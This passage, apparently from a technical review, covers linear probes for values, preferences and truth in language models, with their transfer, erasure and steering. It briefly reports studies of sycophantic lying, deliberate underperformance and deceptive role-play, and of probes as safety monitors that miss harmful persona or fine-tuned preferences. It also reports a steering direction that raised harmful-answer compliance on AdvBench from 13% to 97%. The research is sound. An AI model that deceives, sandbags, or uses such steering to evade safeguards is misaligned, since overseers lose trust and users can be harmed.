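| No way was I going to badmouth my old team. | loyalty | informal | training | −1.5 |
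| We split the tips evenly, cos everyone worked just as hard. | fairness | informal | test | −0.5 |
| The minister declined to criticise her former colleagues. | loyalty | formal | test | 0.5 |

The probe classifies the training texts perfectly and gets both test texts wrong. The AUROC on texts where the value and the style no longer go together serves the same purpose as the benchmark's 30%. An AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the value, 0 means it follows the style, and 0.5 means the two cancel out.

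When the style and the value are perfectly tied, however, the labels fit both equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that theirs is a worst case and that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. A low score then shows only that the style is easier to detect, so varying the strength of the tie is more informative.

Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for fairness and −1 for loyalty, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another is +1 for formal and −1 for informal, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the style is easier to detect. If LDA gives the value a weight of 1, it gives the style a weight of r/(1.25 − r²), where r is the share of training texts that pair fairness with formal style or loyalty with informal style, minus the share with the opposite pairings.

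| Training texts with the tie | Weight on style | AUROC, tie kept | AUROC, tie broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Even when one in ten training texts is a counterexample, the probe ranks most of the tie-broken pairs in the wrong order. The 50% row, where the training data are balanced, gives the upper bound for accuracy on these pairs. The probe in that row scores lower than the others on texts that keep the tie because it doesn't use the shortcut that helps on those texts.

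Half of the runs should tie fairness to formal style and half to informal style, in case the model already associates one of them with fairness. Human readers should also confirm that changing the style hasn't changed the value. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' check, people matched options to the intended combinations of value and feature with 98% accuracy over 210 trials. If readers can't tell that the sentence about the tips concerns fairness, the probe's failure to detect it shouldn't be counted as an error.

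## Testing whether the probe follows the model's own preferences

Labels for the model's own preferences come from its choices, which can change while the wording of the task stays the same. A model that usually picks maths problems over other tasks may avoid them when it is told in its prompt that it finds maths tedious. The probe's score for a maths problem should then fall if the probe detects how the model currently ranks the task, but stay about the same if it detects only the topic. "Preference" here means only a reliable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

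The research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) applies this test to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) later extended the work and revised some of its conclusions.

### Fitting a utility to pairwise choices

The post's 10,000 tasks came from real user conversations, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. The model saw two tasks at a time, with an instruction to choose one and complete it. The researcher then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each task a number μ, its utility, such that

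P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B).

If three tasks have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the model should choose the first over the second 69% of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 84% of the time. An algorithm chose which pairs to compare, favouring those with similar estimated utilities, and each task took part in about 15 comparisons. Maths and fiction had high utilities, and harmful requests had low ones.

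Such choices must be fairly stable to count as preferences. Random noise is a minor problem, because three repetitions with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. But a model that habitually picked whichever task came first would be just as consistent. Swapping the order and labels of the options tests for this, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does for 30 models.

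Choices that stay the same when the options are reordered may still not fit a single ranking. In a Thurstonian model, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that seven open models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the prompt and order fixed. When they asked GPT-OSS 20B whom a runaway car should sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. A probe trained on a single utility per task would then learn an average that may match none of the rankings.

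For many sets of options, though, one ranking is a good approximation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. The Gemma utilities fit less well, which limits any probe trained on them to about 87% accuracy on pairs.

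### Predicting utilities from activations

A utility is a number rather than a yes-or-no label, so the researcher used ridge regression, which finds the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

Each x is the activation at layer 31 of 62, taken at the token that opens the model's reply, after the model has read a single task. The prompt contains no other tasks, which rules out one reader's suggestion, made in response to the post, that the probe might detect which option is likely to come up next in the text. The probe could still detect whether the model is about to comply or refuse. Gilg and colleagues later refitted the probe without the main set of harmful requests, and its direction barely changed (a cosine of 0.96 with the original), so refusals of those requests can't be the main thing it learned.

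The researcher fitted separate utilities for 4,000 new tasks, using half of them to choose λ and the other half to test the probe. On the test half, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.86, and the probe picked the preferred task in 77% of pairs. When the researcher trained the probe on 11 topics and tested it on the twelfth, the correlation was 0.82.

Two baselines show how much of this the text alone can explain. On held-out topics, a probe on Gemma before instruction tuning reached 0.63, and one on the output of a small sentence-embedding model reached 0.35. A commenter objected that the embedding model had only 22 million parameters. With a much larger one, the text baseline came close to the untuned Gemma's 0.63. The main probe's lead over the text baseline is therefore nearer 0.2 than the original 0.47.

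Testing a probe on held-out topics also can't rule out that it detects a descriptive feature shared by many topics. Difficult tasks occur in both maths and coding, and harmful ones in both chemistry and law. If the model avoids such tasks in every topic, a probe for difficulty or harm will transfer across topics without detecting any preference.

### Changing the context but not the task

The researcher therefore changed the model's preferences with sixteen prompts, each stating a love or hatred of one of eight subjects outside the probe's training topics, such as cheese, cats and gardening. For each task, the researcher compared the change in the model's chance of choosing it with the change in its probe score. The two correlated at 0.65 over all tasks and at 0.95 for tasks about the named subject. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because half the prompts express love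 and half express hatred. The changes probably form two clusters, so a probe that gets only the sign of each change right will have a high correlation.

A harder test repeated all the pairwise choices under the new prompts and fitted new utilities, which correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. A probe unaffected by the prompt would correlate with the new utilities at roughly 0.86 × 0.11, or 0.09. The actual probe's correlation was 0.63, and it identified the preferred task in 66% of pairs. This is strong evidence that the probe detects more than the task's topic.

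Other prompts set two preferences against each other. One described the model as passionate about cheese and bored by maths, another described the reverse, and the tasks included maths problems about cheese. Both prompts mention both subjects, so a probe that only detected whether the prompt mentions the task's subject couldn't distinguish them. On the affected tasks, changes in the probe's score and the model's choices correlated at 0.88.

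In the smallest change, one sentence of a ten-sentence biography expressed either fascination or boredom with something specific. When the two versions were compared, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases and second in the other four. Gilg and colleagues found similar results in Qwen 3.5 122B, where the matching task ranked first in 26 of 28 cases.

### Personas

A persona can change a model's preferences without listing the new ones. The researcher gave Gemma four characters and fitted new utilities for each. The probe, trained without any persona, correlated at 0.74 with the preferences of a practical Midwesterner, 0.73 with those of a lover of beauty and 0.38 with those of a villain. For a sadist, whose favourite tasks were harmful requests, the correlation was −0.16. A probe trained on the villain persona correlated at 0.68 with the sadist's preferences,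 so the activations contained those preferences in a form that the original probe largely missed.

Gilg and colleagues tested every pairing of seven personas, including the default assistant. Each probe predicted a new persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. This shows that the probes respond to the change of persona, but the comparison is easy to pass when the two personas' preferences differ greatly. For the 30 pairings without the default assistant, the probes' scores correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona the model was playing and at 0.67 with those of the training persona, so they stayed closer to the old preferences. If a developer trains a probe on the ordinary assistant and the model later adopts a malicious character, the probe may keep ranking tasks much as the assistant would.

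### Values expressed with and without a prompt

Most of these tests change preferences by means of an instruction, so the probe may be tracking the instruction itself. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* shows why this matters. It covers the ten Schwartz values, mainly in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and obtains two directions for each value:

1. The model answers thousands of real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with a prompt telling it to prioritise the value.
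2. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer by whether it expresses the value.
3. Within each condition, the researchers average the activations over each answer's tokens and take the difference of means between answers that express the value and answers that don't.

The unprompted and prompted directions for the same value overlap. The researchers extracted the component that the two share for each value, and these ten shared components formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. To see what each direction adds, the researchers removed the part of it that lies along the other:

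v′ = v − (v·u / u·u) u

Here v is the direction to change and u is the other direction. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B and measured the change in its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale.

| Steering direction | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.21 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 |

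The prompted direction keeps most of its effect without its overlap with the unprompted direction, and much of what remains isn't specific to any one value. Subtracting the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values gives differences with an average pairwise cosine of 0.48. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the mean of these differences raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers on AdvBench from 13% to 97%. The part the differences share therefore seems to promote compliance with instructions in general.

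A probe trained on prompted role-play could easily learn this compliance signal. In the prompted condition, the model obeys its prompt exactly when its answer expresses security, so the labels for "expresses security" and "obeys" are identical. To separate them, the training data would also need prompts that tell the model to disregard security, with examples of the model obeying and disobeying them. Training on unprompted answers and testing on prompted ones would also be a useful check.

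Unprompted answers have a different confound, the user's question. In one published example, an answer about how to get a higher salary expresses achievement, while an answer about how to stop judging oneself by productivity doesn't. Each answer gives the user what they asked for, so the contrast may be weak evidence of what the model itself favours. Comparing several answers to the same question would remove this confound.

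### Separating a preference from an instruction

The conflicting prompts about cheese and maths answer only part of the objection about instructions. They show that the probe doesn't only detect mentions of the subject, but it could still be matching each task to what the prompt says the model likes. Prompts don't change every probe's scores this way. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompted historical personas changed what a model asserted but had little effect on its truth-probe scores.

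In a steering test, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play a sadist and added the probe's direction to the tokens of a harmless task. If the direction meant "obey the persona", this should have made the harmful alternative more attractive, but the model chose the harmless task. The result rules out the simplest compliance account. The direction could still mean "this is the task to do", whatever the reason, and Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't excluded every explanation based on instructions or salience.

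A more direct test gives the model new preferences through training, with no persona in the prompt. For eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to have different characters, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted each version's preferences better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. However, this result uses the best layer for each character, and finding that layer requires labels from the fine-tuned version. Transfer failed almost completely between the ordinary Qwen 3.5 122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Probes trained and tested on the same version had correlations of 0.94 (ordinary) and 0.71 (sadist), while transfer between versions gave −0.10 and 0.05. This failure is serious for safety monitoring because a dangerous preference could come from training and never appear in a prompt.

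Attributing the preference to someone else would also help. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered models towards positive or negative feelings while the models processed passages about one of two zones with meaningless names, then switched the steering off and asked the models to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the steering affected the choice even when the visible text was identical. But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, which suggests the models represented the zone as good or bad for anyone. For a preference probe, the equivalent control would change "You love cheese" to "Your colleague loves cheese". If the model's choices stay the same but the probe's score rises, the probe isn't detecting the model's own preference.

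### Whether the direction affects choices

The correlations don't show that the model uses the direction when it chooses. The post tests whether it does by adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's, on 300 pairs where the model didn't always make the same choice. At the best strength, this changed the chance of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had an average effect near zero. The author calls the causal evidence weak and notes that, for some of these pairs, the model may always pick whichever task comes first.

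The weak effect was probably due largely to the choice of layer. Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma works best at layer 23, well before the layer where the post's probe reads utilities most accurately. At layer 23, steering could move the chance of choosing a task from about 6% to 94%, even under the sadist persona. They picked the largest steering strength after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory, but picking it this way is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

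The same method hardly worked on Qwen 3.5 122B, although the probe predicted utilities slightly better there than in Gemma (0.95 compared with 0.87 at the layers used for steering). In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at the strength used for Gemma changed choices by at most 6 percentage points at any of six layers. At the best of these layers, strengths up to 40 times greater changed choices by only 5 to 17 points, with no steady trend. How a probe is fitted can also matter. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reports that logistic regression probes detected value expression with an F1 of about 0.95, but their directions steered the models less than difference-of-means directions did.

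Adding the probe's direction through steering can change a model's choices, but the model may not need that direction to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices. The model may spread the information over many directions, in which case the probe has found one of several useful signals of preference.

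A direction that controls choices between tasks may also have little influence on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman offered models a reward, such as funding for a policy, for good work and varied whether the reward ranked high or low in the model's own utilities. Judges who didn't know which reward was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece of work 76.8% of the time. A preference probe trained on choices therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it to predict how much effort a model will put into a task.

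## Finding out why a probe fails on new data

When a probe ranks new texts badly, changing the threshold won't fix the ranking, and the right remedy depends on why the direction fails. The model may not represent the concept in the new texts, or not in a form a linear probe can use. It may represent the concept there along a different direction. Or one direction may work for both kinds of text, but the probe didn't learn it because another feature separated the classes in the source data just as well. The invented fairness probe that put four times as much weight on formal style as on fairness failed for this last reason, since every text contained the signal for fairness.

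A probe trained on the new texts tests whether the model represents the concept in them. If it scores near 0.5 despite plenty of reliable labels, no direction at that layer works on those texts, and better source data won't help. Another layer might work, as with negated statements. The score of the probe trained on the new texts also limits how much of the lost performance a better direction could recover.

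A researcher can train one probe on labelled examples of both kinds of text and score it on each separately to find out whether a single direction could work on both. They can also train a probe on several other kinds of text, leaving out the target, to see whether varied data lead to a direction that works on the target.

| Cause of the failure | Target-trained probe | Joint probe, scored on the target | Probe trained on other kinds of text |
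|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the concept in the target texts | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| It represents the concept there along a separate direction | high | often high | near 0.5 |
| The probe missed a shared direction | high | high | high, if these texts lack the cue that misled the probe |

Researchers have run these tests most thoroughly on truthfulness, and one study counts moral verdicts among its kinds of truth.

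### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that models represent correctness differently in each kind of task. Their main model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers trained one probe per dataset to predict the mark from the last layer's activation at the token that ends the answer. The probes worked on their own datasets, so the model represents something about correctness in each task. The probes also transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, but AUROC fell considerably in most other transfers.

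Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since a cosine just under 0.5 is an angle of about 60 degrees. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero, and found that most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights. This small overlap doesn't show that the tasks differ, because when several numbers carry the same information, it is almost arbitrary which of them a sparse probe uses. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, selected the 20 most useful numbers in each of five overlapping samples of the same data, and only four numbers were selected in all five.

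Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that they cluster by task much more than by correctness. This clustering can't explain the poor rankings, because a shift that is the same for every answer in a task doesn't change the AUROC.

Their experiments with several tasks at once are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The researchers then used the seventh task's labels, but allowed only weighted sums of the other six probes, and the result still did worse than the probe trained directly on that task. A probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding their weight vectors.

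A joint probe can do well on two subjects that share no signal by adding the weights for each, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first number in an activation separates correct from incorrect mathematics answers by four standard deviations, while the second is noise. For history answers, the reverse is true. A probe trained on mathematics has the direction (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.998 on mathematics and 0.5 on history. The joint direction (1, 1) keeps the separation of 4 in each subject, but the noise grows by a factor of √2, so its AUROC is Φ(4/√2/√2) = Φ(2), or 0.98, in both. With ten such subjects, the noise grows by a factor of √10 and the AUROC falls to 0.81. A joint probe that does well on many domains is therefore better evidence of a shared signal than one that does well on two, unless the separate signals are so strong that their sum works anyway.

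A single direction did almost as well as the separate probes on all seven tasks, so Azizian and colleagues go too far in concluding that the different representations of truth are irreconcilable. Their results do suggest that a developer with labels for six tasks can't count on finding a direction that works on the seventh. Their choice of layers may have made transfer harder. They used the last layer and one three-quarters of the way through the model, and middle layers tend to transfer better.

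Whether a probe works on new data can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict correct answers on three datasets and tested each on the other two. In a Llama model, the probes were 18.9 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label on their own datasets, and 15.2 points more accurate on the others. In Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes were less accurate on average than this baseline. Accuracy depends on where a probe's threshold is set, so misplaced thresholds may account for part of the failure.

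### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying and three co-authors, argues that probes often miss a shared direction. It proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, with some useful in only one domain and others in several or all.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For four kinds of truth, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made each one false:

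- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as the rules for drawing inferences;
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor").

The fifth kind, ethical truth, uses 4,000 short scenarios from the commonsense part of ETHICS. The user describes an action, and the assistant replies that it is wrong or that it is not wrong. The label records whether this verdict is correct. A probe for ethical truth differs from a probe for wrongness because it should give a high score both to condemning a theft and to approving of a favour.

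Two further datasets contain lies. To build the one for sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out its own answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert who states an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the reply counted as a lie. The matching honest case used the same biography and question, but the expert stated the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

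In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the researchers prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements are then what the user asked for, so the researchers label true statements as lies. The remaining three datasets, on insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance, come from earlier research on deception.

Every probe did well on its own dataset, so the model represents the relevant distinction in each. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four. For example, training on definitional truth and testing on empirical truth gave an AUROC of 0.99. Some of this transfer may come from how Gemini made claims false, since one of its methods was adding "not". That cue wouldn't help with the ethical verdicts, where the right answer is often "not wrong", so transfer to and from ethics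 is more convincing. It suggests that the model represents accepted moral verdicts and accepted facts somewhat similarly, at least in the uncontroversial cases in ETHICS.

The same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, but the two scores mean different things. On sycophantic lying, 0.55 means the probes detect almost nothing. On the inverted data, the labels are reversed, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, and a perfect detector of whether the model does what the user asked would score 1. A score of 0.55 there could come from a mixture of the two, and it is a failure only if the probes were supposed to detect dishonesty in the researchers' sense.

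A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. Its direction can't represent literal truth, because the same true statement has to score high after an ordinary request and low after the request to be dishonest. It could partly represent whether a reply fits the request. In four of the five truth datasets, the user asks for a fact, so only a true claim fits. The joint probe may also add several unrelated directions together, as in the mathematics and history example.

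Probes trained on factual data detected sycophantic lying better in base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, than in chat models. Probes trained on the four factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that later training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that undoing the change in the activations makes a model less sycophantic. In two pairs of Qwen models, the directions for sycophancy and factual truth moved apart only when the probes had a stronger penalty on their weights, so the effect depends partly on how researchers fit the probe.

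### What a successful joint probe shows

The researchers conclude that a general direction exists but that transfer failed because training on one domain didn't find it. The joint probe does show that a common direction exists, but it was trained on labelled examples of sycophantic lies, and training without them didn't find that direction. Even training on four kinds of factual truth together gave only 0.62 in the 70B chat model. A developer who has no examples of a particular kind of lie needs to know whether training on the other nine datasets would find a direction that detects it. Azizian and colleagues ran that kind of test on their seven tasks and got poor results.

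Learning theory makes the same distinction. A standard upper bound on a classifier's error on target data is the sum of its error on source data, the dissimilarity between the source and target data, and the smallest combined error that any one classifier can reach on both. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) calls the classifier with that smallest combined error the ideal joint hypothesis, and notes that good transfer isn't guaranteed if its error is large. A successful joint probe shows that this error is small, but the other two terms could still be large.

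The joint error still matters when source and target activations look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives an example where the two datasets overlap perfectly, yet the better a classifier does on the source, the worse it does on the target. This could happen to a value probe if the same feature marked acceptable acts in one dataset and wrong acts in the other. A single probe trained on both datasets with only that feature would fail, which would reveal the conflict.

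### Comparing directions by their effect on the data

Azizian and colleagues inferred separate representations partly from low cosines between probes, but two probes with a low cosine can still give similar scores. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs of domains, including some where a probe trained on one domain worked almost perfectly on the other. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the thousands of other directions with little effect on their scores.

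Mahalanobis cosine similarity ignores such differences. It weights the cosine by the covariance of the activations, which makes it equal to the correlation between two probes' scores. The researchers used it to compare each source probe with the target-trained probe, computing the covariance matrix S from the target activations. Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

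Why the two should be related follows from a short derivation. Suppose the target texts fall into two equally common classes, with normally distributed activations that have the same covariance matrix C within each class. Let δ be the difference between the class averages. The best linear probe for the target is then the LDA direction, t = C⁻¹δ. For a source probe w:

1. The source probe separates the target classes by s = w·δ / √(wᵀCw) standard deviations, so its AUROC is Φ(s/√2).
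2. The target probe separates them by d′ = t·δ / √(tᵀCt). Since δ = Ct, this equals √(tᵀCt).
3. Replacing δ with Ct in the formula for s and dividing by d′ gives s/d′ = wᵀCt / √(wᵀCw · tᵀCt). This is the Mahalanobis cosine with C in place of S.

Therefore s = cos · d′, and

AUROC = Φ(cos · d′/√2).

If the target probe has an AUROC of 0.95, d′ is 2.33, and a source probe with a cosine of 0.3 should reach 0.69.

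The published cosines use S, which also includes the gap between the classes: S = C + δδᵀ/4. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the formula for this version:

cos = (s/d′) · √((1 + d′²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

The same cosine then corresponds to a lower AUROC, as this table shows for a target probe at 0.95.

| Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC, using C | AUROC, using S |
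|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

When the cosine uses S and d′ is large, the relation is nearly linear, with AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 · cos. Ying and colleagues found a good linear fit across three models and 24 datasets, including truthfulness, gender classification and standard language benchmarks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosines. R² is lower if the target probe is a difference of means (0.79) or if the cosine uses C (0.83).

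The measure can't predict how a probe will do on unlabelled data, because the target probe needs target labels. A researcher who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly. The measure is useful for diagnosis, because it can show that two directions that look unrelated rank the target texts in much the same way.

Even as an explanation, R² = 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. The estimated d′ of the target probes was above 20 on every dataset, far more than an AUROC of 0.95 or even 0.999 would imply. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so that its scores on those texts nearly match the labels. In that case the formula reduces to s/√(4 + s²), which is the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target labels. AUROC also measures how well those scores separate the labels, so the two were bound to agree closely. The fit doesn't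 explain why only some directions align.

If researchers do use ordinary cosines, they need to know how high a cosine to expect from two samples of the same kind of data. Lee and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported answers, on three datasets. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.12. When they split one dataset, TruthfulQA, into two parts with different question categories, the cosine was 0.85, so sampling error can't explain the low cosine between datasets. Lee and colleagues think the datasets differ in the types of hallucination they contain, not only in format. But the two parts of TruthfulQA share a format and labelling method, which would also make their directions similar. Splitting the Moral Foundations Vignettes in half would similarly show whether the small sample could explain the low cosines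 between moral-foundation directions from two datasets.

### Erasing a concept

Instead of comparing directions, a researcher can remove one from the activations and see which probes stop working. *LEACE* (2023) proves when this succeeds completely. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, on any of the usual measures of loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that correlates with the label, and undoes the rescaling. With two classes, this amounts to

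x′ = x − δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ)

where w is the LDA direction and μ the overall average. The LDA probe determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction is along the difference of means.

In the toy data used to compare fitting methods, δ was (2, 0), w was (5, −4) and μ was zero. The wrong text at (3, 2) has a score of 7, so it moves by −0.7 · (2, 0) to (1.6, 2). The acceptable text at (1, 2) has a score of −3 and moves to the same point. The other six texts also form pairs, each with one wrong and one acceptable text that end up at the same point, so no classifier can then tell the classes apart.

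*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction w from the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. One round is often not enough. Removing (5, −4) from the toy data leaves only the perpendicular direction, (4, 5), which still ranks 10 of the 16 pairs correctly. INLP therefore finds two orthogonal directions for wrongness, although the classes differ by a single vector. In practice, too, projecting out the difference of means once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022). The number of directions INLP finds is therefore a poor guide to how many separate features a model has.

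Lee and colleagues found that hallucination detection fell to chance (0.499) when they removed the difference of means. The theorem implies that the same would happen with almost any two-class concept, so the result isn't evidence that the model uses only one direction.

### Two erasure experiments on truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses both methods. The first experiment, called Stratified INLP, looks for directions at the two ends of the range, those that work everywhere and those that work in one domain:

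1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction, and repeat to collect several general directions.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of similar domains, to remove directions that only some domains share.
3. Train probes on each domain separately, using what remains of the activations.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. The probes from the last step were still accurate in their own domains but close to chance in most others. They failed to transfer partly because the procedure had already removed whatever did transfer. Surprisingly, a lot of domain-specific information remained. That information may concern truth, but it may also include cues particular to one dataset, such as the way Gemini made fictional claims false. Testing the domain-specific directions on a second dataset from the same domain would help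 distinguish these possibilities.

The second experiment uses LEACE to look for directions that some domains share and others don't:

1. Choose one kind of truth, such as fictional, and fit the eraser to its labelled statements.
2. Apply the eraser to the activations from every dataset.
3. Retrain a probe on each dataset and test it on all of them.

Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect on their own data. But when tested on other domains, a retrained probe still worked on some and failed completely on others, depending on which kind of truth the researchers had erased. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that each eraser removed at most one direction because the labels have two classes. Removing that one direction was enough to disrupt transfer between domains not used to fit the eraser.

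The researchers infer that different groups of domains share different directions. They fitted a model in which each group of domains can share some capacity, and it assigned the most capacity to groups of three to six domains. The model assumes that shared capacity can only help transfer, so it can't represent a probe that transfers below chance, such as the one trained on expectation-inverted lying.

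A more basic problem is that the researchers' earlier argument also applies after erasure. They argued that poor transfer doesn't prove that a shared direction is absent, because the probe may have missed it. If a definitional probe retrained after erasure no longer works on empirical claims, a shared direction may still exist that the probe didn't find. Training joint probes on the erased activations would settle this. Until someone does, the results show only that probes come to rely on different directions after erasure, not that the shared ones are gone.

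### Whether the model uses the direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also tests whether its directions affect what a model does, using Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, the researchers compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered the model along directions from Stratified INLP. Domain-specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

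These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one, so steering mostly adjusted the model's confidence. The test also suited the domain-specific directions, most of which came from factual data. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The general direction, which mixes factual truth with sycophancy, might do better on a test of whether the model gives in to a user.

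How a direction is computed may matter as much for steering as how general it is. INLP uses a probe's weights, and Sadeghi and Becker found that good probe weights make poor steering directions. They compared directions between LDA and the difference of means in three models, adjusting the strength so that each had the same side effect on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. In the toy data, the LDA direction (5, −4) subtracts x₂ to cancel noise, but the classes don't differ in x₂, so steering along it also changes something unrelated to the label. Multiplying (5, −4) by the covariance matrix of all the activations gives (7, 0), which points along the difference of means. Repeating the truth experiment with differences of means,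 both general and domain-specific, would test whether general directions steer badly.

Other concepts show the same gap between detecting and steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. Steering along it barely changed the model's behaviour and made fabrication worse. A different direction, for refusing to answer, did change behaviour but was a weak detector.

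Removing a direction tests whether the model's behavior depends on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this for grammatical properties. Removing a direction and steering with it can give different results, as they did for the preference direction in Gemma.

A monitor only needs the direction to be present, so a general truth direction could help detect lies even if it can't help prevent them. When a value probe fails on new data, though, testing whether the model uses the direction can help to find the cause. A researcher could erase the source direction while the model gives verdicts on both crowd-written scenarios and cases from court judgments, and erase random directions as a control. If only the verdicts on the scenarios change, the model probably relies on something else when it judges the court cases, and a probe for those cases would have to find that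 instead.

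## Training probes that transfer better

If a model represents a concept in the new texts but the probe missed the direction, training the probe differently may help. Researchers have tried changing the training texts, limiting the directions a probe can use, adding a question to the prompt, reading something other than the activation, and combining tokens in other ways. Only some of these methods need labels for the new texts. This matters because a developer with plenty of those labels can simply train on them.

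### More varied training data

The probe trained on every kind of truth at once did well on all of them, but its training data included labeled examples of each kind. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is a harder test. The researcher trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once.

*When Benchmarks Lie* does this for probes that detect malicious prompts, with 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets.

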